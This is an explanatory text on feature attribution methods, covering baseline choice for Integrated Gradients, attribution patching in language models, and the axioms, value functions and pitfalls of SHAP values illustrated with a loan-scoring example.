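Income gets most of the credit in the first row, all of it in the second and none in the third. The average input scores 5.5, which is higher than the average score of 4.5. To explain how far an input's score is from the average score, one can average the attributions over many baselines, a method called expected gradients.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, demonstrated the effect on a climate network. They trained the network on simulations to predict the global mean temperature, with natural year-to-year fluctuations removed, from a map of one year's surface temperatures at 10,512 grid points. The network predicted 15.4°C for a simulated 2022 map, and they explained this prediction relative to several baselines.

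- Against a map of zeros, for which the network predicts about 0°C, the shares add up to 15.4°C. Most of the credit goes to the band between 55°S and 55°N. The question is why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the answer is largely the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics.
- Against the average map for 1850–1880, which gives 14.1°C, the shares add up to 1.3°C. They are concentrated in places such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean. The high latitudes get little credit despite strong warming there, perhaps because their temperatures fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide.
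- Against the map for 2025, which gives 15.7°C, the shares add up to −0.3°C. The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean stand out. A strong El Niño pattern in the 2025 map does not, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard it.

The Himalayas are therefore important for explaining warming since the nineteenth century but unimportant for explaining why the planet is not at 0°C. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, gave almost the same maps as Integrated Gradients when both used the same baseline. In this network, the choice of baseline affected the maps far more than the choice of method, although Mamalakis and colleagues note that the network was small and close to linear.

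Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral for every purpose. For example, with a black baseline, every black pixel gets a share of exactly zero because it matches the baseline, even if the network recognises the object by its black parts.

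Users of Gradient×Input make the same choice without realizing it, so Higgs and colleagues class it as an "implicit-baseline" method. If an applicant has no job, Gradient×Input gives employment a share of zero, no matter how many points being unemployed takes off the applicant's score.

### Shares are not directions

An attribution, like a gradient, has one number per feature, but reading it as a direction in which to change the input can be misleading. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) illustrates this with the function f(x) = x1 − x2 at the input (1, −1), where the output is 2.

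The gradient is (1, −1). With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies this elementwise by the change (1, −1) and returns (1, 1). If we move the input in the direction (1, 1) by any amount t, the output stays at (1 + t) − (−1 + t) = 2.

Hui and colleagues accept that each feature's share is correct. Each feature contributes one point, x1 because it is above its baseline and x2 because it is below its own. The share of x2 is positive because its slope and its change from the baseline are both negative. Raising x2 would still lower the output. The sign of a share, unlike that of a slope, shows only whether the feature's departure from the baseline raised the output.

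Hui and colleagues object that scientists want more than this. A forecaster looking at a map of shares over the Pacific may take it for a pattern of ocean temperatures that would bring about an El Niño. Hui and colleagues therefore ask for a pattern that reproduces the forecast when added to the average state in the amount present in the input. The direction (1, 1) fails this test because the input (1, −1) contains none of it. Completeness does not guarantee such a pattern, so the example shows a problem with this reading of the shares, not with the arithmetic.

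### Attribution patching

For most inputs there is no experiment that corresponds to moving a feature to its baseline. Inside a language model there is. Researchers who want to know which internal parts produce a behaviour run the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, for example with two names swapped. They then take the activation of one component (the numbers it computes) from one run, insert it into the other, and let the later layers recompute. This is activation patching. If a is the original activation, a + δ the replacement and M the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct next word, the measured effect is

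Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Measuring each component's effect takes a separate run, which is slow when there are many thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass by taking ∇M(a)·δ, the slope times the change. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore group it with Gradient×Input in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Unlike in the loan example, anyone can check the estimate by running the real intervention.

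*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with measured effects for 14 combinations of model and task, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the measured effects. It was 15% to 22% on a task about choosing the right name and 42% to 69% on recalling facts. The two tasks also used different kinds of prompt change, a name swap in the first and a random word in the second, so the gap may not come from the tasks. Errors this large can hide a component. In GPT-2, one attention head (a unit that moves information between words) had the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

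Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found no improvement in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations and had been a suspected source of the error.

Averaging slopes along the patch, as Integrated Gradients does, should remove the error, because completeness makes the total equal to Δ. With ten steps, it cut the error on the name task in GPT-2 from 18% to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17% with ten steps and 19% with about forty steps' worth of compute. More steps should have helped if curvature were the only problem, so some of the reported error may have another source, such as a mismatch between the change being estimated and the one being measured.

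Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer, took the median error of a representative sample of these and added it to the remaining estimates. Compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in a model with 32 billion parameters. Corrections learned on some prompts and applied to others were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for the name task in one model.

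The estimates were close to useless in at least one system, π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) patched π0.5 and found a correlation of only 0.089 between estimated and measured effects, which was not statistically significant. For instruction changes involving a direction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

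## What a SHAP value computes

SHAP values usually account for the difference between a prediction and the average prediction over a background distribution, such as a lender's past applicants. To compute them, we need a value function, which gives the model's output when only some of the features are known. The Shapley value then turns these outputs into one number per feature.

### Joining orders

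If we know nothing about applicant A, a reasonable guess at A's loan score is the average score, 4.5. We then learn A's features one at a time and revise the guess after each, until we know all of them and the guess equals A's score of 7. We credit each revision to the feature we just learned. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its revisions over all possible orders, as with a single baseline.

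The known features form a coalition S, and the guess is the value function v(S). The marginal contribution of feature i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). If Sπ is the set of features that come before i in the order π, the Shapley value of i is

φi = (1/d!) · Σπ [v(Sπ ∪ {i}) − v(Sπ)],

where the sum covers all d! orders of the d features.

This formula works for any value function. The one used here keeps A's own values for the features in S, draws the other features from the data independently of A's values, and averages the scores:

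v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)].

Other ways of filling in the absent features can give different results. Game theorists normally set the worth of the empty coalition, v(∅), to zero, but here it is the average prediction. *Shapley Sets* (2023) notes that the value function therefore has to account for a nonzero baseline. Marginal contributions are differences, so subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's value leaves them unchanged.

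The loan score is min(x1, 5) + 2·x2·x3. Learning A's income, x1, replaces the average capped income of 4 with A's capped income of 5. This raises the guess by 5 − 4 = 1 whatever else we know, so the SHAP value of income is 1. The formula does not use the second income record, x4, so learning it never changes the guess and its SHAP value is 0.

The job and the savings affect only the bonus, 2·x2·x3, whose expected size depends on which of the two we know.

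| Known about A | Expected bonus |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Has a job | 1 |
| Has savings | 1 |
| Has both | 2 |

The guess rises by 0.5 when we learn the first of job and savings, and by 1 when we learn the second. Each of the two comes first in half of all orders, so each gets (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A's SHAP values are therefore (1, 0.75, 0.75, 0). They add up to 2.5, which is A's score of 7 minus the average of 4.5.

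### The weighted formula

Many orders put the same features before i, so we can sum over coalitions instead. If S contains |S| features, we can arrange them before i in |S|! ways and arrange the remaining features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. This gives the more common form of the Shapley value,

φi = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i.

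To apply it to A's job, we can leave out x4, because removing a feature that never contributes does not change the other features' values. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for income alone, 1/6 for savings alone and 1/3 for income and savings together. The job adds 0.5 to the first two coalitions and 1 to the other two, so

φ2 = (1/3)·0.5 + (1/6)·0.5 + (1/6)·1 + (1/3)·1 = 0.75.

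The coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/d, because feature i is equally likely to be in any position in a random order. The empty coalition and the coalition of all the other features each have a weight of 1/d, since each is the only coalition of its size. In a model with many features, each medium-sized coalition has a tiny weight, because 1/d is divided among the many coalitions of that size.

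### SHAP values beside slopes

Applicant B has an income of 4 and is otherwise the same as A. B's capped income equals the average capped income, so B's SHAP value for income is 4 − 4 = 0. The job and savings get 0.75 each, as they do for A. The three values add up to 1.5, which is B's score of 6 minus the average score of 4.5.

| Income | Slope of the score | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|
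| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 (applicant B) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 (applicant A) | 0 | 1 |

The slope is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the SHAP value is 1 for A and 0 for B. Both measures are correct. The slope shows that a slightly higher income would raise B's score but not A's, and the SHAP value shows that A's income puts A ahead of the average applicant, while B's does not. Two people ranking features by "importance" would disagree if one used slopes and the other used SHAP values.

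SHAP values are calculated from the model's output at the input itself and at mixtures of the input's values with values from the data. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) points out that, contrary to popular belief, SHAP values do not depend on how the model behaves near the input. In the loan example, adding sin(π·x1) to the score changes nothing at incomes of 2, 4, 6 or 8, so every applicant keeps the same score and SHAP values, but A's income slope rises from 0 to about 3.1.

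*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that we can also get a SHAP value by computing the Shapley value against one baseline at a time and averaging the results over the data. Against applicants with incomes of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the Shapley values for A's income are 3, 1, 0 and 0 points, which average to 1. The values for B's income are 2, 0, −1 and −1 points, which average to 0. B's income makes a difference in three of the four comparisons, but the differences cancel.

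Using the average applicant as a single baseline would instead give A's income an attribution of 0, as it did with Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee list this shortcut as an approximation justified when the model is linear.

### Four axioms and one answer

Averaging over orders is only one way to deal with features that contribute jointly. The usual argument for it is that no other rule satisfies certain axioms. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four such axioms for feature attribution. Let D be the set of all features.

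- Efficiency, which is completeness under another name, requires the values to add up to the output difference: φ1 + ... + φd = v(D) − v(∅).
- Symmetry requires equal values for features that contribute equally to every coalition. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φi = φj.
- The null player axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that never contributes. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φi = 0.
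- Linearity requires the values for a weighted sum of two games to be the same weighted sum of their values: φi(a·v + b·w) = a·φi(v) + b·φi(w).

Shapley needed only three axioms because his efficiency axiom included the null player axiom. *Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states his efficiency axiom this way: if the players outside a group T never affect any coalition's worth, the values of the players in T must add up to v(T). Adding a null player to such a group does not change its worth, so that player must get zero.

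The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In any single order, the revisions add up to v(D) − v(∅) because each one starts from the guess the previous one produced, so their averages over all orders also add up to v(D) − v(∅). The other three axioms follow directly from the formula.

No other rule satisfies them. *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) gives a short proof that starts with very simple games and then builds every other game from those. To apply the proof here, we must first subtract v(∅) from v so that the empty coalition is worth zero.

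1. Take a game in which a coalition is worth α if it contains every member of some set T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T never contribute, so they get zero. The members of T contribute equally, so they get equal values, and by efficiency each gets α/|T|.
2. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each non-empty set T, and there is only one way to choose the amounts αT. For a single player, the amount is what that player is worth alone. For a larger set, it is the set's worth minus the amounts already assigned to the smaller sets inside it.
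3. By linearity, a player's value in the whole game is the sum of that player's values in the simple games, so φi is the sum of αT/|T| over all the sets T that contain i.

Game theorists call the amounts αT Harsanyi dividends. For applicant A, they are 1 for income, 0.5 for the job, 0.5 for the savings, 0.5 for the job and savings together, and 0 for every other set. The job's SHAP value is its own 0.5 plus half of the joint 0.5, which is again 0.75.

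Linearity is the most contested of the four. Without it, other rules can also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe one that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among the other players. It would give A's income, job and savings 0.83 points each. In a linear model, it would usually give a feature with a tiny coefficient as much as one with a huge coefficient. Kumar and colleagues accept that linearity is needed to get sensible answers for additive models, but they doubt that it has the same justification for other models. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient".

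Linearity does have a practical meaning if a lender averages the scores of two models, since the SHAP values of the average score are the averages of the two models' SHAP values. But the proof above also applies linearity to many other games, most of which do not come from any model the lender uses. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game v even if they are imposed only on v's subgames, in which only some of the players take part, and on sums and differences of these subgames.

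The axioms pick out one division for each value function v, but they don't help to choose v. A different way of filling in absent features gives a different v with its own Shapley values. Whether satisfying the axioms makes a number a measure of importance is a separate question.

### Lundberg and Lee's axioms

Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP from a different list of properties. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency. "Missingness" gives zero to any feature that the input lacks, so it has no effect when the input has a value for every feature, as it does for A and B. "Consistency" compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its SHAP value must not be smaller in the second.

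Consistency comes from Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*. Young's theorem replaces linearity and the null player axiom with consistency but still needs symmetry. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was redundant in their setting because consistency implied it.

Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, disproves this claim with a counterexample. The counterexample uses one fixed order for every model instead of averaging over all orders. The revisions still add up to the output difference. Consistency also holds, because each feature's value is one of its marginal contributions, so if all of its marginal contributions are at least as large in the second model, its value is too. But the result depends on the chosen order. In van Batenburg's example, two features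 are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, so the first feature in the order gets 1 and the other gets 2. For applicant A, an order in which savings come before the job would give 0.5 to savings and 1 to the job, although the formula treats the two identically.

Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem has the wrong weights. In one of his examples, it gives values that add up to 1 instead of 2. He proves a corrected theorem with four conditions: local accuracy, missingness, and versions of symmetry and consistency restricted to the features present in the input. The SHAP value is still the only solution under these conditions, but anyone who relies on the theorem has to assume symmetry. Most people would probably accept that assumption, though some researchers drop it to give causes priority over their effects.

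### Linear and additive models

SHAP values are easiest to interpret when the model is linear, f(x) = β0 + β1·x1 + ... + βd·xd. Filling in an absent feature with draws from the data replaces its term, βj·xj, with the average of that term, βj·E[Xj]. Revealing feature i therefore changes the guess from βi·E[Xi] to βi·xi, whichever other features we know. Every marginal contribution is the same, so there is nothing to average, and

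φi = βi·(xi − E[Xi]).

The gradient of this model is βi for every input, while the SHAP value also depends on how far the feature's value is from its average. An applicant with exactly the average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even if income has a large coefficient. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula but state that the constant added to these values is β0. It should be the average prediction, which equals β0 only if the terms βj·E[Xj] add up to zero, for example when every feature has a mean of zero.

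The same reasoning applies when each feature has its own curve instead of a straight line. Statisticians call such a model a generalized additive model, or GAM:

f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd).

The SHAP value of feature i is then fi(xi) − E[fi(Xi)], the height of the feature's curve at xi relative to its average height. In the loan example, the SHAP value of income is min(x1, 5) − 4, which gives the −2, 0, 1 and 1 in the table of incomes. So if we plot many applicants' SHAP values for income against their incomes, the points lie on the lender's income curve, shifted down by 4. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this holds even when the features depend on one another, provided that we fill in absent features without regard to the present ones. They also tested it on a GAM trained on travel survey data. For the feature they plotted, the estimates from standard SHAP software lay almost exactly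 on the model's curve.

For a GAM, SHAP values fully describe how each feature affects the score, at least at the feature values that occur in the plot. This property is much stronger than efficiency, and it depends on the model having no interactions.

### How interactions are split

A GAM can include interactions if we add terms for pairs of features, triples and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg show that every value function of the usual kind corresponds to exactly one way of writing f as such a sum. Its terms are the Harsanyi dividends, now considered as functions of the input. With fij for the term that belongs to features i and j, the SHAP value of feature 1 in a model with three features is

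φ1 = f1 + (f12 + f13)/2 + f123/3.

Each term is split equally among the features it involves.

If the absent features are drawn independently of one another, this sum is also the functional ANOVA decomposition, which statisticians use to divide the variance of a function among its inputs and their interactions. Herren and colleagues stress that the equal split holds for any value function, whereas the ANOVA interpretation requires independence. Income, job and savings are independent in the loan data, so the score decomposes into

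f(x) = 4.5 + [min(x1, 5) − 4] + (x2 − 0.5) + (x3 − 0.5) + 2·(x2 − 0.5)·(x3 − 0.5).

For A, the last term is 0.5, and SHAP gives half of it to the job and half to the savings.

Once we have split the interaction, we can't recover it from the SHAP values. Suppose another lender uses the score

g(x) = min(x1, 5) + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 − 1,

which has no interactions. Applicant A also scores 7 with this lender, the average is also 4.5, and the SHAP values are again (1, 0.75, 0.75, 0). But the two lenders would respond differently if A's circumstances changed.

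| | First lender (f) | Second lender (g) |
|---|---|---|
| A's score now | 7 | 7 |
| After losing the job | 5 | 5.5 |
| After losing the savings too | 5 | 4 |

A reader who has only A's SHAP values can't tell which lender produced them, and so can't predict what losing the job would cost.

Comparing applicants would reveal the difference. Having a job always has a SHAP value of 0.75 with the second lender, but with the first it has 0.75 for someone with savings and 0.25 for someone without. If we plot many applicants' SHAP values against a feature's value, points at different heights above the same feature value are therefore a sign of interactions. With the first lender, an applicant without savings gets the 0.25 even though they receive no bonus and would have the same score without the job. The credit comes from the coalition in which we know about the job but not the savings, so a bonus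 still seems possible.

Kumar and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. The expected output is zero for every coalition except the full one, so each feature gets f(x)/d regardless of its own value. If the features are 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues conclude that SHAP values are as uninformative about such a model as an equal split would be about a linear one. Equal credit is arguably a reasonable way to divide the total in this example, since neither feature produces any output on its own, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if one of the features changed.

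Reporting the interactions separately avoids the problem. Bordt and von Luxburg propose "n-Shapley Values", which assign values to groups of up to n features. These are ordinary SHAP values when n = 1 and the full decomposition when n = d. With n = 2, A would get 1 for income, 0.5 for the job, 0.5 for the savings and 0.5 for the pair, which distinguishes the first lender from the second. But the list of values gets long, since 30 features have 435 pairs.

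How much interaction the ordinary SHAP values hide depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average degree of interaction in four kinds of classifier on four datasets and found large differences between the classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input from the most similar training examples, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than a GAM. So a model can contain many interactions that SHAP values hide without being more accurate because of them.

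### Signs and directions

As with Integrated Gradients, the sign of a SHAP value depends on how the feature's value compares with the reference, and doesn't show which way to change the feature. An applicant with an income of 2 has a SHAP value of −2 for income, but earning more would raise their score. Applicant A's SHAP value for income is positive, even though earning more wouldn't change A's score.

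In the loan example, a reader who knows that lenders favour higher incomes will probably not be misled. The risk is greater when the best value of a feature lies somewhere in the middle. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1, whose output is 2, has a SHAP value of 2. Since the SHAP value is positive and x is above average, this person might try to increase x further, but the output is already at its maximum and any change in x would lower it. People at x = 3 and x = −1 both have an output and a SHAP value of −2, but to raise the output, the first would need to decrease x and the second would need to increase it.

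*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* therefore adds a separate indicator of direction to each value.

The indicator, which the 2021 paper calls a "derived trend", is +1 if the feature's value is lower than in a comparison group of inputs and −1 if it is higher. The comparison group typically consists of inputs with the desired outcome. The direction therefore comes from this group, not from the SHAP value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that users can't reliably infer the right direction from any attribution method that is both complete and linear.

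### Values of zero

With the value function used here, a feature that the model ignores always gets a SHAP value of zero, but a feature that the model uses can also get zero. The lender uses B's income and ignores B's second income record, yet both get zero. B's income gets zero because it contributes the same amount to the model's output as the average income does.

Contributions can also cancel within a single comparison. Let f be the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, and compare the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at both. Switching either input to 1 first raises the output to 1, and switching the other then lowers it back to 0. Each input contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both get a SHAP value of 0, even though changing either input alone at (1, 1) would change the output to 1.

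In terms of Harsanyi dividends, each input has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −2. The pair's dividend is split equally between the inputs, so each input's SHAP value is 1 − 1 = 0. Bordt and von Luxburg note that a feature can also get zero when it takes part in several interactions with different signs. Whether the cancellation is exact depends on the reference. If all four combinations of the two inputs are equally likely in the background distribution, the average output is 0.5, and each input at (1, 1) gets −0.25.

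To show that a feature is a null player, we would have to check that its contribution to every coalition is zero. This would show only that the feature makes no difference for this input and background distribution, and the feature could still matter for another applicant.

### Exact values and estimates

Software usually has to estimate SHAP values, because there are too many coalitions to evaluate and the average that defines v(S) has to come from a sample. Kernel SHAP fits a linear regression to the values of a selection of coalitions, giving a coalition of s features the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s)·s·(d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. If every coalition is included, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. Herren and colleagues explain that the standard software starts with the smallest and largest coalitions, then moves towards the middle sizes. In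 their example with six features, the twelve coalitions of size one and five are enough if no interaction involves more than two features. The regression also forces the estimates to add up to f(x) − v(∅), so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are right. Errors in v(S) also affect the estimates. If a sample of applicants had an average capped income of 4.1 instead of 4, B's SHAP value for income would be −0.1 instead of 0. Bordt and von Luxburg found that small samples can also produce spurious effects for single features when the model contains only a high-order interaction. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of decision trees, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its original version and Kernel SHAP estimate different value functions.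 The two can therefore disagree even when neither makes an estimation error.

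## What it means for a feature to be absent

A trained model needs a value for every input. The lender's program cannot score an applicant whose income field is blank, but the Shapley calculation needs an output for every coalition, including those without income. To define v(S), we must decide what to put in the empty fields. Researchers have proposed several rules, and applicant A's SHAP values depend on which one we pick.

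### Four value functions

The simplest rule is to give absent features their values from a fixed baseline x':

v(S) = f(xS, x'rest).

The resulting values account for the difference between A's score and that of one reference applicant. A's income gets 5 points against a baseline of zeros, but 0 against an applicant with an income of 6 and no job or savings, because both applicants' incomes are above the cap.

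Another rule, the one used so far, is to draw the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones:

v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)].

Researchers call these SHAP values marginal or interventional. They describe how the program's average output changes as we type A's values into its input fields and fill the other fields at random. Income gets a SHAP value of 1, and the second income record, x4, gets 0.

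We could instead draw the absent features only from applicants who match A on the present ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

These values, called conditional or observational, describe how our expectation of A's score changes as we learn facts about A. The two income records are always equal, so whichever we learn first raises the expected capped income from 4 to 5, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of all orders, so each gets 0.5, even though the formula ignores x4.

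The last rule uses a causal model of the features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(XS = xS)].

The symbol "do", from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that someone sets the features in S to these values from outside, and any features they influence then change too. The resulting SHAP values describe how such changes would alter the average score, so they depend on which features cause which. Suppose a clerk copies the second income record, x4, from the first, x1. Changing x4 doesn't change x1, so x4 gets 0 and x1 gets 1. If the clerk copies x1 from x4 instead, setting x4 to 8 also sets x1 to 8, and each gets 0.5, even though the data look the same in both cases.

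| Rule for absent features | Income (x1) | Job | Savings | Second record (x4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Baseline with income 6, no job, no savings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent draws | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Conditional draws | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Causal, x4 copied from x1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Causal, x1 copied from x4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

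Independent, conditional and causal draws would all give the same values if the features were independent and none influenced another. The dispute is about which to use when features are related, as they are in most real datasets.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they then assumed that the features were independent, which allows values for the absent features to be drawn without conditioning on the present ones. Much of the software therefore departs from the definition of SHAP whenever features are correlated.

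The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values can't settle which rule for absent features is better, because it applies to each v separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the variety of rules makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is too strong as a claim about the theorem itself, which still rules out every other way of dividing up a given v. But it is a fair objection to citing the theorem as proof that one set of SHAP values is the only correct explanation of a prediction.

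Sundararajan and Najmi trace the confusion to there being two functions, the model f and the value function v. Shapley's axioms apply to v. With conditional draws, x4 is not a null player in v, because learning it raises the expected score from 4.5 to 5.5. The null player axiom therefore holds, even though x4 gets half a point and f ignores it. They found the same effect in a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional draws gave the other seven nonzero values too.

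"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" favors stating the axioms as conditions on f, including a "dummy" axiom that gives zero attribution to any feature f never uses. It recommends the fixed-baseline version and proves a separate uniqueness result for it. An analyst still has to choose the baseline, and the attribution for A's income can be anything from 0 to 5 depending on that choice.

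SHAP values can seem to violate even symmetry when it is applied to f. Take f = x1 + x2 with independent features that can each be 1 or 2, where x1 is 2 with probability p and x2 is 2 with probability q. At the input (2, 2), the SHAP values are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry, since f treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree because they think a value further from its average should get more credit for an output that is far from average. This seems right if the question is why the output differs from the average.

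### The case for independent draws

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was correct and their definition was wrong. The argument starts from the purpose of the explanation, which is to find out what made a program produce an output. This is a causal question about the program, with its inputs as the causes.

They then separate the inputs from the real characteristics they represent. An applicant's income and the number in the income field are normally equal, but someone could type a different number into the field. Doing so would not change the contents of any other field. If we set some of the inputs to A's values in this way, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so

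E[f(X) | do(XS = xS)] = E[f(xS, Xrest)],

where "do" now refers to typing values into the program. This is exactly the value function with independent draws. It requires no knowledge of how income, jobs and savings affect one another in the world.

Conditional draws measure how the expected score changes when we learn a feature's value. When we learn that A's second record is 8, we also learn that A's first record is 8, and the first record is what raises the score. Crediting the second record confuses evidence about a cause with the cause. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this could mislead a fairness audit, because conditional SHAP values could suggest that a lender's model uses a forbidden feature even after the lender has removed it.

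Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. They argue that this would move the software further from the right answer.

### Inputs that never occur

Independent draws can produce combinations of values that no applicant has ever had. When A's income of 8 is present and x4 is absent, three draws in four pair the 8 with a second record of 2, 4 or 6. This is harmless for the original formula, which ignores x4, but it can matter a great deal for other models.

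Suppose the lender adds a fraud rule that deducts four points if the first income record exceeds the second. No applicant has ever triggered it, so all scores stay the same. With independent draws, however, revealing A's income before the second record, x4, adds an average penalty of three points, because the drawn x4 is lower than A's income three times in four. Income contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in this order and 1 in the reverse order, for an average of −0.5. The second record gets an average of 1.5 because revealing it after income removes the penalty. A's high income now appears to count against A, while the conditional values are unchanged.

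Janzing and colleagues could reply that the rule is part of the program and the SHAP values correctly reflect it. That is a reasonable answer when somebody wrote the rule, but nobody chose how a neural network treats mismatched records, and the training data did not test how it treats them.

This is the main objection Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) raise in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the set of inputs that satisfy the regularities in the data, such as x4 = x1. Models that agree on the manifold can differ elsewhere, as the functions fk did. Such models get the same SHAP values under conditional draws, but generally not under independent draws. If the lender rewrote its formula to use min(x4, 5) instead of min(x1, 5), every applicant would keep the same score, but under independent draws A's point for income would move to the second record.

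A developer could exploit this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The average SHAP value for sex fell to zero in the second version when computed with independent draws, but was similar in both versions when computed with conditional draws. Kumar and colleagues also cite work in which a model discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates.

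The result an auditor should want depends on the purpose of the audit. If the law forbids using the sex field, a value of zero with independent draws is relevant evidence. If the concern is that men and women get different predictions, the conditional value is more informative, because other features can stand in for sex. But we can't tell from it whether the network reconstructs a person's sex from those features or uses them for some other reason.

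Frye and colleagues also tested whether SHAP values identify the features that make a point an outlier. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. For most points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A standard outlier detector classified all the points correctly. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless the five largest SHAP values went to those five features. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional draws produced far fewer errors.

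The errors arose because combining features from a "0" point and a "1" point creates an artificial outlier. The detector was arguably right to flag these mixtures, but comparing a real outlier with artificial ones is a poor way to find out what makes the real one unusual. The test also favoured conditional draws because Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves and could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which analysts of real data never know.

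### The difficulty of conditioning

We can estimate a conditional expectation by averaging the model's output over the people in the dataset who match on the known features, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can go badly wrong. Suppose the lender records incomes to the cent and nobody else has exactly A's income. Learning either income record then identifies A, so the expected score jumps to 7, and learning the job or savings afterwards doesn't change it. A's value for the job drops from 0.75 to about 0.21, and each income record rises from 0.5 to about 1.04. If every feature value were unique, all the features would get equal shares regardless of the model.

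One remedy is to count people as matching if their feature values are close enough. Sundararajan and Najmi tried two definitions of "close", one-tenth and one-fifth of a standard deviation, and got different SHAP values. Another remedy is to fit a second model to the data. Frye and colleagues propose either a model that generates plausible values for the absent features or one that predicts v(S) directly. These methods can handle many more features, but errors in the second model also affect the SHAP values, so a surprising value could reflect either model.

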